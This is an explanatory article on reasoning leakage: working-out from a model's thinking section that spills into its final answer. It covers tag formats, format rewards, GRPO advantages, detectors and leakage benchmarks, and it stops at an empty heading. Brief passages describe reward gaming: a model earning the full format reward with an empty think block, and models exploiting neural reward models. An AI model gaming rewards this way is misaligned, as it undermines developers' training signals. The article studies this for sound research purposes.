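# Penalising reasoning that leaks from the thinking section into the final answer

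## Thinking sections, final answers and what counts as leakage

A reasoning model is a language model trained to work a problem out in writing before it answers. Its output has a thinking section, marked off by tags or a channel label, and a final answer. In the thinking section, the model tries approaches, checks its arithmetic and drops false starts, sometimes over thousands of words. The final answer is everything the model writes for the user outside that section, including any explanation. Most commercial products hide the thinking section or show only a summary, so the final answer is what people read.

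A model's final answer sometimes includes working-out that belongs in the thinking section, such as a plan, a "wait, let me check", or a draft that the model abandons two lines later. This is called reasoning leakage, and one remedy is to lower the reward that leaking responses earn during training.

### Tags, channels and parsers

A language model emits one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the thinking section comes out of the same process as everything else. Reasoning traces "really are just text", as Ronacher (2026), in *What Is Reasoning*, puts it. The markers around them are special tokens, vocabulary entries that the software reserves for structure, but the words in between are ordinary words. The DeepSeek and Qwen models use a pair of tags. Asked how long a train takes that leaves at 14:50 and arrives at 17:15, such a model might emit this:

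> *(opening think tag)* 17 minus 14 is 3, so three hours... no, 15 is less than 50. Count up instead. 16:50 is two hours, then 25 minutes more. *(closing think tag)* The journey takes 2 hours 25 minutes.

GPT-OSS, a pair of models whose weights OpenAI released in August 2025, labels channels instead. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, lists separate channels for reasoning, tool calls and final output in its format, called Harmony. The same reply would look like this:

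> *(channel marker)* analysis *(message marker)* 17 minus 14 is 3, so three hours... no, 15 is less than 50. Count up instead. *(end marker, then a marker that starts a new assistant message)* *(channel marker)* final *(message marker)* The journey takes 2 hours 25 minutes. *(return marker)*

A program called a parser then splits the stream. vLLM, software for running open models, returns two fields, "reasoning" and "content", according to vLLM's *Reasoning Outputs*. The similar program SGLang makes the same split, and its *Reasoning Parser* traces the convention to the interface DeepSeek designed for its R1 model. The parser uses only the markers and ignores the meaning of the text, so if a model closes its thinking section and keeps deliberating, that text goes into "content" and the user sees it. Only training keeps the reasoning inside the markers, which is why Ronacher calls the destination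 of reasoning tokens a learned convention.

### What a format reward checks

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the training recipe that made this layout common. Its first model, R1-Zero, learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone. The model attempted problems, a program scored each attempt, and training made high-scoring attempts more likely. DeepSeek prompted the model to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another. The score was the sum of two equally weighted rewards. The accuracy reward came from a verifier, a program that compared the boxed final answer with the known solution or ran submitted code against test cases. The format reward was for using the think tags correctly.

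On AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over training. Its responses grew much longer, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became far more frequent. The reward was for correct answers and correct tags, and no term in it counted words like "wait".

The format reward is a shallow check. TRL, a training library from Hugging Face, includes a function for it, and Hugging Face's *Reward Functions* describes that function as returning 1 if the reasoning sits between the two tags and 0 if it does not. The pattern, which Mintlify prints in its copy of the documentation, requires the response to begin with the opening tag, contain no second opening tag, and have a closing tag somewhere later. It places no other limits on the text. Hugging Face's own tests for the function list a response with nothing between the tags as valid. So a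 model could leave its thinking section empty, reason at length in the answer, and still receive the full format reward.

Checking only for tags makes sense because a tag is a fixed string that simple pattern-matching can find reliably. Whether a paragraph is deliberation or explanation depends on its wording, so a person or another model has to judge it. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for its reasoning tasks because it had seen models learn to exploit them in large-scale training. String-matching can also fail. In *Chat template foot gun with DeepSeek distilled models*, a discussion thread of the Open R1 project, developers noticed that their software had already placed the opening tag in the prompt. The reward function checked only what the model wrote after the prompt, so it was unlikely to find a match.

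The accuracy reward does not penalise reasoning that leaks into the final answer, because a verifier that extracts a boxed number gives the same score whatever surrounds the box. The later stages that turned R1-Zero's recipe into R1 added a reward model for helpfulness that scored only the final summary. But DeepSeek trained that model entirely on non-reasoning questions and kept the rule-based rewards for mathematics, code and logic, so the wording of the final answer still earned no reward on the problems that require the most reasoning.

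### Hybrid models and the empty think block

Long thinking is slow and expensive, and many questions do not need it. A hybrid reasoning model is a single model that can answer in either thinking or non-thinking mode. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team built one. They took a model that already reasoned well and fine-tuned it on a mixture of responses with and without thinking. The examples without thinking kept the thinking tags but left nothing between them. This empty think block kept the format consistent. It also let developers turn thinking off by putting the empty block into the prompt, so that the model continues from a thinking section that is already closed.

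Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* that the prompts for Qwen3's two modes differ by only four tokens: the two tags and the blank line after each. Both modes use the same weights, so in non-thinking mode the model still has everything it learned about reasoning in writing, but these tokens make it less likely to reason that way.

Other developers build the switch differently. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) records that GLM-4.6V-Flash appends a no-thinking flag to the user's message, while for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash the mode is a setting in the program that prepares the prompt. Ronacher found that a lone closing tag turns thinking off in DwarfStar, a program for running DeepSeek models. GPT-OSS has no such block. A line in its system prompt (the standing instructions before the conversation) sets the level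 of effort, and the model itself may or may not open the analysis channel.

In each case "non-thinking" describes a setting or a marker, and the text that follows may still contain reasoning. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) discusses models that choose their own mode. Training software identifies the mode from the first token and counts a response as non-thinking if it opens with the closing tag. The paper includes one such response to a problem about a morning walk. After the first closing tag, the response reasons at length, using "Wait" and "Alternatively", then emits the tag again and gives the correct answer, 204 minutes.

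### Three versions of one answer

Take the train question again. Here are three final answers that a user might receive.

| Version | Final answer |
|---|---|
| Clean answer | The journey takes 2 hours 25 minutes. |
| Polished explanation | From 14:50 to 16:50 is two hours, and from 16:50 to 17:15 is another 25 minutes, so the journey takes 2 hours 25 minutes. |
| Leaked working-out | Let me work this out. 17 minus 14 is 3, so three hours. Wait, 15 is less than 50, so that can't be right. Counting up from 14:50 gives two hours to 16:50, then 25 minutes. So 2 hours 25 minutes. |

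A verifier would give all three the same score. The polished explanation and the leaked version even share the same decisive step. But the explanation presents only the steps that worked, in order, for a reader, while the leaked version also includes the search for them.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) draw the same line in *Beyond Correctness*. They count an answer as leaking if it shows traces of internal process, draft analysis, self-correction or stray thinking markers. A concise, polished explanation does not count. Their instructions to the judge, the language model that labels the responses, cover many borderline cases. Headings such as "Analysis" and "Step 1" are acceptable, as is a tidy derivation when the user asked for one, and length alone is never leakage. First-person narration such as "let me look first" does count, and so does "let us analyze these one by one", even when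 neat bullet points follow. That last rule is strict, since many human teachers write this way.

The label "reasoning leakage" covers only the visible style of the text. As Wang and colleagues note, a model's written rationale need not match the computation that produced its answer, so a leaked "wait" doesn't prove that anything private has escaped. The label also excludes leaks of private data and of test answers. The "leak penalty" in *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) targets leaks of test answers. Zhu and colleagues use "thinking leakage" for a more closely related but still distinct effect, the part of a model's improvement in non-thinking mode that comes from reactivating its thinking mode. Reasoning leakage is often a visible symptom of that effect.

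### Where leakage appears

Leakage can occur even when the thinking section was not cut short. The model finishes that section, then hesitates or starts again in the final answer. The leaked text in these cases looks mostly redundant, so removing it should do little harm, though a model may still catch a late error by reasoning in the answer.

In non-thinking mode, the final answer is the only place where the model can write anything down, so a leaked calculation there may be what got the answer right. Most leakage also happens in this mode. Wang and colleagues ran 25 models in both modes on 2,415 questions about images, and every model leaked more often with thinking off. Moonshot's Kimi-K2.6 leaked in 47.4% of its non-thinking answers and 0.1% of its thinking ones. With thinking on, only the three smallest Qwen3.5 models leaked in more than 5% of answers. Wang and colleagues picked the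 questions to provoke failures, so these rates are a poor guide to everyday use.

Reasoning can also end up in code comments or tool calls, the structured commands a model uses to run a program or a search. Ronacher reports that older models with thinking disabled would reason inside shell commands, printing their thoughts to a destination that discards them. A check that covers only the prose of an answer would miss this. But a sentence of planning near a tool call is not leakage if it is meant for the user. OpenAI's guide to Harmony, quoted in the bug report *Errors in chat template compared to spec*, describes a commentary channel where the model may tell the user which tools it is about to call.

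### GRPO and the advantage

Most training experiments on leakage use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how well a response should score. GRPO drops that network and compares each response's score with the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

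A training step starts by sampling a group of $G$ complete responses, or rollouts, for one prompt. DeepSeek used 16 per question for R1. The verifier gives each rollout a reward $r_i$, and any bonus or penalty goes into the same number. The advantage of rollout $i$ is then its reward minus the group mean, usually divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

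A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. Zhu and colleagues calculate advantages for groups of five, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. If only one rollout is correct, it gets an advantage of +1.79 and each wrong one gets −0.45. If four are correct, each gets +0.45 and the wrong one gets −1.79. A rare success on a hard question therefore affects training much more than a routine success on an easy one. If all five have the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

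The division by the standard deviation is optional. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) warns that this way of computing advantages introduces biases with trade-offs, and some variants, such as Dr. GRPO, leave the division out. The choice matters a great deal when penalties are small. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and leaking subtracts 0.05, then a group of five correct rollouts of which one leaks has rewards of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0.95. With the division, the leaking rollout gets −1.79, exactly what a wrong answer would get among four right ones. Without it, the leaking rollout gets −0.04. If instead two of the five are wrong and one of the three correct ones leaks, the division gives the leaking rollout about +0.67 and the other two correct ones +0.76, so training still reinforces the leaking rollout, only slightly less than the clean ones.

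The last step turns advantages into changes to the model. In the token-level form that *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets out, each token $t$ of rollout $i$ has a ratio $\rho_{i,t}$, its probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. Training maximises the average over tokens of

$$\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

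The clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability far in one update. Zhu and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.2. Many versions also subtract a term that keeps the model close to a reference copy of itself.

The advantage $A_i$ has no token index, so the same value applies to every token in the rollout, in both the thinking section and the final answer. If a rollout reaches the right answer after a "wait" in its final answer and gets a positive advantage, the update raises the probability of the "wait" along with that of the step that solved the problem. Likewise, a penalty for leakage also lowers the probability of the preceding thinking section unless the developers restrict it to the tokens of the final answer.

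## Deciding when leaked reasoning is a fault in the answer

A verifier scores a clean answer and a leaking one alike, so the case for a penalty depends on what leakage does to the person reading. Suppose a shop's chatbot runs in non-thinking mode. A customer asks the price of a £240 coat with 25% off in the sale and a voucher for a further 10% off the sale price. The chatbot replies:

> I should keep this short and not mention the staff discount. The two discounts add up to 35%. 35% of 240 is 84, so the price is £156. Wait, the voucher applies to the reduced price. 25% of 240 is 60, which leaves £190. No, £180. Then 10% of 180 is 18, so £162. Let me check it the other way round. 10% off 240 is 216, and 25% off 216 is 162. That matches. The coat costs £162.

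An editor could cut this to:

> The coat costs £162. The sale takes 25% off £240, which leaves £180, and the voucher takes 10% off that.

| | Leaked | Cleaned |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 79 | 20 |
| Retracted statements | 3 | 0 |
| Words before the correct price | 53 | 3 |

The retracted statements are that the discounts add up to 35%, that the price is £156, and that £190 remains after the sale reduction. Chat programs usually display text as the model produces it, so the customer sees £156 before the correction, and someone who skims may think that is the final price. The opening sentence also reveals a staff discount that the shop wanted to keep secret.

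The extra words cost money because developers typically pay for commercial models by the token, as *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) points out. They also take longer to hear. At 150 words a minute, a voice assistant would take about 32 seconds to read out the first reply and 8 seconds to read out the second.

Long replies may also hurt the rest of the conversation, because they stay in the model's input at every later turn. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) compared simulated conversations that used the same model and instruction. On five of six tasks, performance was 10–50% higher in the conversations with the shortest replies than in those with the longest. But a conversation that is going badly might lead to longer replies, so length may not be the cause.

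### How readers cope with raw reasoning

The evidence on how leaked reasoning affects human readers is indirect. Researchers have tested raw thinking sections, longer explanations and deliberate corrections on people, but apparently haven't compared how people respond to the same final answer with and without leakage.

*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) is the closest match. The study gave 100 people five questions with answers and one of four kinds of reasoning, with 25 people per kind. Asked whether they could follow each step without confusion, people who read raw thinking sections from DeepSeek-R1 typically gave 3.46 out of 5, against 4.54 for readers of short summaries and 4.28 for readers of polished explanations. They also found the task more mentally demanding (4.65, against 2.87 and 2.92) and much more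 frustrating. These ratings are opinions, and the study didn't test whether people understood less. The summaries were also under 100 words, so the study can't separate the effects of mess and length.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The 179 participants estimated the probability that an answer was right after reading an explanation, which ranged from a bare statement of about 9 words to a long version of roughly 60 to 120. The chance that someone put more confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, where guessing gives 0.5. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found a similar gap between confidence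 and accuracy among 28 people who tried to predict how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Explanations raised their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

Word count alone is a poor reason to call an answer faulty, because the evidence that length harms understanding is mixed. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) found that each extra 100 words in a tutoring reply was associated with about 20% lower odds that the student then showed understanding. The study did not vary length experimentally, so students in more difficulty may simply have received longer replies. Concrete elaboration was associated with better understanding even after controlling for length. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) found no consistent link between length and difficulty in real conversations.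 In its finance conversations, longer replies were associated with less misunderstanding when the text was hard to read.

### Steps that help people check

People seem to check answers better when they can see the steps. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people solutions by GPT-5 in six formats, some with a single planted error. People picked out the faulty step 95.5% of the time with plain step-by-step working, against 60.0% with direct answers. They also raised fewer false alarms on correct solutions (7.7% against 12.5%). The comparison somewhat favours step-by-step working, since a direct answer offers little text in which to locate an error. The step-by-step solutions also averaged about four steps, so they resemble the polished explanation that the definition of leakage allows.

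More structure didn't reliably help. The most popular of the six formats, the favourite of 26% of participants, sets out a plan before carrying it out, but people using it found the faulty step only 57.1% of the time. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested self-contained, labelled steps on 80 people. The model's output was about three times as long as ordinary step-by-step working, partly because of the labels. People rated the labelled steps easier to use and more useful, but they correctly judged 62% of answers, against 68% with the ordinary working, a difference that was not statistically significant. User ratings are therefore a weak guide to whether an answer's layout helps people catch mistakes.

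### What readers may lose when the working disappears

With the thinking section hidden, the final answer may be a user's only sign of how the model got there. Even messy reasoning can carry useful information. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave people hard entrance-exam problems with answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong. Each of the five versions of the study had 25 participants, and three of the versions bear on leakage:

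| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and raw reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and a polished argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that raw reasoning makes people accept answers regardless of correctness, but in their figures acceptance of wrong answers hardly changed. If anything, readers did slightly better with the raw reasoning than with the polished argument, though they called it helpful less often (56.5% of the time against 83.0%). Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so the four-point gap on wrong answers could easily be chance.

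Visible contradictions can also make people less likely to follow a wrong answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a model's help. Explanations made them more likely to follow the model whether it was right or wrong. But three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the model stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and South America's as 430 million. People followed wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it didn't. The researchers hadn't planted the contradictions, so something else about those three questions may explain the difference.

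Messy answers are wrong more often. Wang and colleagues labelled answers for leakage and three other faults: repetition, unresolved contradiction and reasoning that doesn't support its conclusion. Among the longest sixth of answers, about 86% of the incorrect ones written with thinking off had at least one fault, compared with 56% of the correct ones. With thinking on, the figures were 52% and 22%. If training removes these faults without correcting the errors, readers lose an unreliable sign that an answer may be wrong.

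A model can give the same warning more clearly by stating its doubt. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, people trusted answers much less when the explanation began with "I am not sure". When the researchers looked only at judgements in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, they found that people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A penalty should therefore discourage a page of second thoughts but not a plain "I am not certain of this figure".

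Self-correction can also build trust. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), people who saw a social chatbot correct its own misinformation took this as a sign of honesty. When a web page or an expert made the correction instead, people described lasting damage to their trust. A chatbot that has already misinformed someone owes that person a correction, but in the coat reply the customer had not seen the £156 before, and the model could have left it out. *Watching AI Think* (2026) found that visible thinking changed how much people trusted a chatbot and how empathetic it seemed. That thinking consisted of supportive or expert-sounding reflections designed for display, so the result is weak evidence about accidental leakage.

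Some tasks require the answer to show its reasoning. A tutor might include the £156 calculation to explain why two successive discounts can't be added together. A mathematical proof has to include every step its conclusion depends on. A proof by contradiction starts with a claim that it later disproves, so a rule that counted retracted statements as faults would penalise a valid proof.

### Speech systems that think aloud

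A speech model that reasons before answering leaves the user in silence. *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud* (Ao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Meta that fills the silence. The main model reasons in text while a much smaller one produces one sentence at a time about the main model's progress. The first sentence comes straight after the user's question, and later ones follow when the reasoning reaches an interim conclusion. If the speech runs out before the reasoning ends, the system requests another sentence. Once the reasoning is finished, the system cancels any sentence it has not yet turned into audio.

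On spoken mathematics questions, thinking aloud cut the silence from 12.82 seconds to 0.36. Accuracy was 87.6%, against 88.5% for a version that reasoned silently first. The speech delayed the answer by running on for 4.34 seconds after the reasoning had finished. Without the rules for adding and cancelling sentences, it ran on for 19.92 seconds. In a blind comparison on 50 questions, with three annotators per question, annotators preferred the think-aloud version in 85.3% of judgements. The version it was compared with stayed silent until the answer, so the result doesn't show whether people valued the content of the progress sentences or just the sound of a voice.

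The progress sentences differ from leakage because the system writes them for the listener and keeps its raw reasoning private, but they can sound much like it. One sample reply opens with "Okay, I need to figure out how many fish disappeared", the kind of narration that the judge in the study by Wang and colleagues is told to flag. Another wrongly says that the shore is 64 feet away, when the question gave 64 seconds. In a mock-up, the user interrupts, corrects the figure and gets the right answer, but the system's developers haven't built or tested the interruption. The system also feeds its spoken sentences back to the main model to keep the final answer consistent with them, so an early mistake could presumably carry through.

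### Which uses warrant a penalty

A penalty is most justified for text that could be cut without the reader losing a result, a reason or a warning. Even then, if the model needs a calculation in non-thinking mode, turning thinking on may be better than penalising the calculation. The table applies this test to five uses. Its recommendations are judgements, since no experiment has compared penalties across these uses.

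| Use | What belongs in the answer | What does not | Is a penalty warranted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice assistant | The result first, then a brief reason. A short progress sentence if the wait is long. | Drafts and retracted figures read aloud | Yes, for the final reply. Exempt progress speech composed for the listener. |
| Coding agent | What changed, which tests ran, known problems, and notice of the next action | Deliberation in the reply, in code comments or in shell commands | Yes, and it should cover comments and commands as well as prose. |
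| Tutor | Steps, hints, and wrong turns that the tutor labels and explains | Accidental wrong turns, and notes about the tutor's instructions | A light one, from a judge that knows the text is a lesson. Counting reflection words would punish good teaching. |
| Proof | Every step the conclusion depends on, including assumptions that the proof refutes | Abandoned approaches and failed calculations | Only for abandoned attempts, and only if proofs stay correct and complete. |
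| Parsed output, such as a form that another program reads | The fields the program expects, with any doubt in a field of its own | All other text | Usually not. A strict format check catches stray text, so a penalty is useful only for leakage inside free-text fields. |

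## Measuring how much a model leaks

A training run produces far more responses than people can read, so a penalty for leakage needs an automatic detector. Researchers have used three kinds. The first counts reflection words, the second has a judge apply a written definition, and the third compares the probability a model assigns to the text under a thinking prompt and under a non-thinking prompt. They can disagree about the same response because none measures exactly what a reader would object to.

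### Counting reflection words

The simplest detector is a word list. Zhu and colleagues search each response for "wait", "hmm", "alternatively" and "actually", for "no" followed by a comma at the start of a sentence, and for "let me" followed by "check", "verify", "think" or any word that begins with "re". The search ignores capitalisation and counts "but wait" once. It takes almost no compute and always gives the same result for the same text.

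A count per response and a count relative to length can give different results. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on a language model from the software company JetBrains, compares mathematics rollouts from near the end of two training runs. Without the developers' concision measures, the average rollout had 7.3 reflection words, or 0.75 per 1,000 characters. In the production run, which penalised such words, it had 0.6, or 0.21 per 1,000 characters. The count per response fell by a factor of 12, but the density fell only by a factor of 3.6, because the rollouts also became shorter. Judging by these figures, they shrank from roughly 9,700 characters to 2,900. It's worth reporting both measures, because the count per response shows how many of these words readers have to get through, while the density is a better sign of whether the style changed.

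A word list misses deliberation phrased in words that aren't on it. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tracked "wait" across 120 models and training checkpoints. One model, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, wrote it only 0.2 times per 1,000 tokens, but opened sentences with "but" 98.3 times and with "perhaps" 28.1 times. Deliberation may also contain no marker words at all. *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng, 2026) stopped two small reasoning models from writing a long list of such words, and found that the models could still check and revise their work in other phrasing. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, blocking the words raised the larger model's accuracy from 38.7% to 41.5%.

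The same count can also mean different things in different models. Kou and colleagues planted arithmetic errors in partial solutions and checked whether OLMo-3, an open model, wrote "wait" within the next two sentences. Before reinforcement learning, it did so after 47.1% of the flawed solutions and 19.9% of the correct ones. Afterwards the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%, so some of the extra "waits" were responses to real errors and others were not. Lowering the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 0.6, which makes the output less random, also raised the trained model's rate from about 13 per 1,000 tokens to 76.5. These counts cover all of a model's reasoning, but comparisons of final answers need the same care.

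Broader lists catch more leaks but raise more false alarms. The list that Yu and colleagues blocked includes "I", "we", "Let" and "Consider", which was reasonable for their experiment but would flag nearly every answer if used as a detector. *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces* (2026) counts "Step 1:" and "step by step", which often introduce a polished explanation. Its search skips code blocks and quotations, so it avoids flagging dialogue in a short story but misses working-out in code comments.

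Some researchers therefore report length as well. *Path-Lock Expert* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that on the AIME 2024 competition problems, Qwen3-4B averaged 12,506 tokens and 0.17 reflection words per answer with thinking off, and 16,466 tokens and 98.35 reflection words with thinking on. A non-thinking answer of that length very likely contains working that the word list missed. But another table in the paper lists 4,636 tokens and 2.54 reflection words for the same model and problems, so these figures evidently depend a lot on the set-up. Length also can't distinguish leakage from a long proof.

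The same team checked its word count against a judge, GPT-OSS-20B, which sorted responses into no reasoning, reasoning in the visible answer, and reasoning inside the thinking section. In non-thinking mode, the judge found visible reasoning in 92–100% of the Qwen3 answers it assessed. *Path-Lock Expert* says the word count had already flagged these answers, which would mean the count rarely flags answers without reasoning. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) says the figures cover non-thinking answers in general. That would mean the count misses most of the reasoning, because Qwen3-8B wrote only 113 reflection words on a set of 500 mathematics problems, so at most 23% of its answers can have contained one.

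The judge's verdicts also depended on a loose definition of reasoning. As a control, the team used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has no thinking mode, and the judge consistently labelled its answers "no reasoning". Yet that model averaged 703 tokens per mathematics answer, far too long for a bare result. The judge apparently classed its working as explanation and the Qwen3 models' working as reasoning, and the three category names don't define the boundary between the two.

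### A judge with a written definition

Wang and colleagues, a different team from the one behind the last two papers, developed PatternEval, the benchmark from *Beyond Correctness*. They give its judge much fuller instructions. Their definition includes traces of working-out but excludes polished explanation. The judge must score each response 1 or 0 and give a one-sentence reason based on the text.

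Under the instructions, narration such as "let me check" counts as a leak, as do reversals ("what I said earlier was wrong") and exposed decisions ("my preliminary judgment is"). The instructions allow a brief justification, a short elimination of alternatives, and a comparison of several options for the user's benefit. An incorrect answer does not by itself count as a leak.

The rule on "let us analyze these one by one" is the most debatable. The instructions count the phrase as leakage because it leads the reader through the model's working process. Because the label is all or nothing, an answer with one such phrase counts the same as a page of false starts. A model with a chatty teaching style could therefore get a high leakage rate even if its answers contained no false starts. Anyone using the rate to justify a penalty should check how much of it comes from this rule, for example by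 rerunning the judge without it. The English phrases are translated from Chinese instructions, so the rule may fit English idiom less well.

The judge checks for leakage before it considers contradictions or unsupported reasoning. If a contradiction occurs inside leaked deliberation, the judge counts it only as leakage. This avoids counting one passage twice, but it means the leakage rate affects the other rates. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, the smallest Qwen model in the benchmark, turning thinking on cut leakage from 32.2% to 13.5%, while contradictions rose from 26.9% to 34.5%. Some of that rise may come from this rule, because when there is less leakage, the judge counts fewer contradictions as leakage.

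### How closely judges agree with people

To choose a judge, Wang and colleagues had people label 2,500 responses for all four of the benchmark's faults. The responses came from training versions of Hy3-Vision, a Tencent model, answering questions of the same types as PatternEval's, but none from PatternEval itself. Three language models had first labelled a larger set of candidate responses. The team selected responses so that the three models agreed on about 70% and differed on 30%, and so that about 70% had at least one predicted fault.

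They then tested five judges, four of them both with and without the image. Precision is the share of a judge's flags that people agreed with, and recall is the share of people's flags that the judge found. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high. The table shows the scores for Hy3, which judged from text alone, and the range across all nine set-ups.

| Fault | Hy3 precision | Hy3 recall | F1, all set-ups |
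|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage | 98.7% | 83.0% | 90.2–95.3% |
| Repetition | 84.2% | 80.7% | 81.6–88.2% |
| Contradiction | 48.8% | 69.8% | 56.1–62.5% |
| Reasoning that doesn't support its conclusion | 49.5% | 57.1% | 41.8–64.5% |

Leakage is far easier to judge than contradiction, probably because a judge can spot "let me look again" in one sentence, but to find a contradiction it has to compare statements that may be paragraphs apart. Hy3 missed about one leak in six and hardly ever flagged a leak that wasn't there, but more than half of its contradiction flags were wrong.

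A judge with high precision on this set may be less precise elsewhere, because leaks were common in it. If half of the 2,500 responses leaked, Hy3's figures would imply that it wrongly flags about 1.1% of clean responses. If a model leaks in only 1% of its answers, a judge with those error rates would flag 1.9% of them, and more than half of those flags would be false. The false-alarm rate also varies with the style of the text. Seed-2.0-Pro, the judge that Wang and colleagues eventually chose, flagged only 0.29% of GPT-5.5's non-thinking answers, so it wrongly flagged at most that share.

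A judge's errors do the most damage when they change during training. Kou and colleagues had a panel of people label 60 sentences from OLMo-3, taken before and after reinforcement learning, according to whether each revised an earlier step. By the panel's labels, the rate of revision rose from 1.3% to 15.9%. One judge's labels instead showed a fall, from 26.0% to 12.9%, while a second judge's showed a rise from 1.5% to 12.9%. Many researchers would have accepted the first judge's agreement with the panel, which was 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The study measured revision in reasoning text rather than leakage in answers, but people measuring leakage should also check a judge on responses from both the start and the end of a training run.

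### Leakage in 25 models

Of PatternEval's 2,415 image prompts, 1,181 test visual perception, 579 involve reading text or charts, and 655 require knowledge and reasoning. The judge saw only the final answers. Across the 25 models, the median leakage rate was 24.3% with thinking off and 3.0% with thinking on, though rates varied widely between models in both settings.

| Model | Leakage, thinking off | Leakage, thinking on |
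|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47.39% | 0.13% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 42.07% | 3.55% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 32.22% | 13.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.35% | 1.45% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 25.71% | 2.98% |
| Seed-1.6-Vision | 24.28% | 2.84% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 22.28% | 3.98% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.93% | 1.93% |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 4.51% | 2.09% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.12% | 0.17% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.29% | 0.00% |

These rates don't measure how often models leak in ordinary use. Wang and colleagues started by collecting failures, especially difficult non-thinking responses, and then looked for more prompts of the same kinds. They also kept fewer prompts from categories where answers mostly had to match a fixed format. Favouring prompts that caused non-thinking failures probably raises the rates and widens the gap between the thinking and non-thinking modes, though selection alone is unlikely to explain a gap as large as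 Kimi-K2.6's.

The mix of questions matters just as much. With thinking off, Kimi-K2.6 had at least one of the four faults in 87.8% of its answers to general reasoning questions but only 3.2% of its answers to questions about recognising what a picture shows. A company whose users mostly ask for captions could see very little leakage from a model near the top of the table.

Seed-2.0-Pro was both the judge and one of the models tested. Language models sometimes favour their own output, so its low score is worth checking with another judge. It did not favour all Seed models, at least, since it gave the older Seed-1.6-Vision a score of 24.28%.

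A model that rarely leaks can still give poor answers. GPT-5 Nano hardly leaked with thinking off, but 28.2% of its answers gave reasoning that didn't support the conclusion. Clean answers can also be less accurate. With thinking off, GPT-5.5 answered 59.2% of the questions correctly and Kimi-K2.6 answered 66.5%, although GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead with thinking on (74.9% against 73.2%). Kimi-K2.6's leaked working may have helped it, but the two models differ in too many other ways to tell from this comparison.

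### Why longer answers have more faults

Longer answers were more likely to have faults in both modes. Wang and colleagues separated each model's correct and incorrect answers, then compared each group's average length with the share of its answers that had any of the four faults. The correlation was 0.64 with thinking off and 0.84 with thinking on. The same pattern appeared when they sorted individual answers into six groups by length.

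This doesn't show that length causes leakage. A hard question can produce both a long answer and a lot of second thoughts. Leakage may also cause length, since leaked deliberation makes an answer longer, and repetition, one of the four faults, adds length by definition. Longer answers also give the judge more chances to find a fault. If every 100 words had a 2% chance of containing a phrase the judge objects to, the judge would flag 2% of 100-word answers and 18% of 1,000-word ones, even though the writing was equally clean. Separating these explanations would take an experiment that varied the length of the same model's answers to the same questions.

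Even among answers of similar length, those written with thinking off had more faults, so length doesn't account for the whole difference between the modes.

### Comparing the text under two prompts

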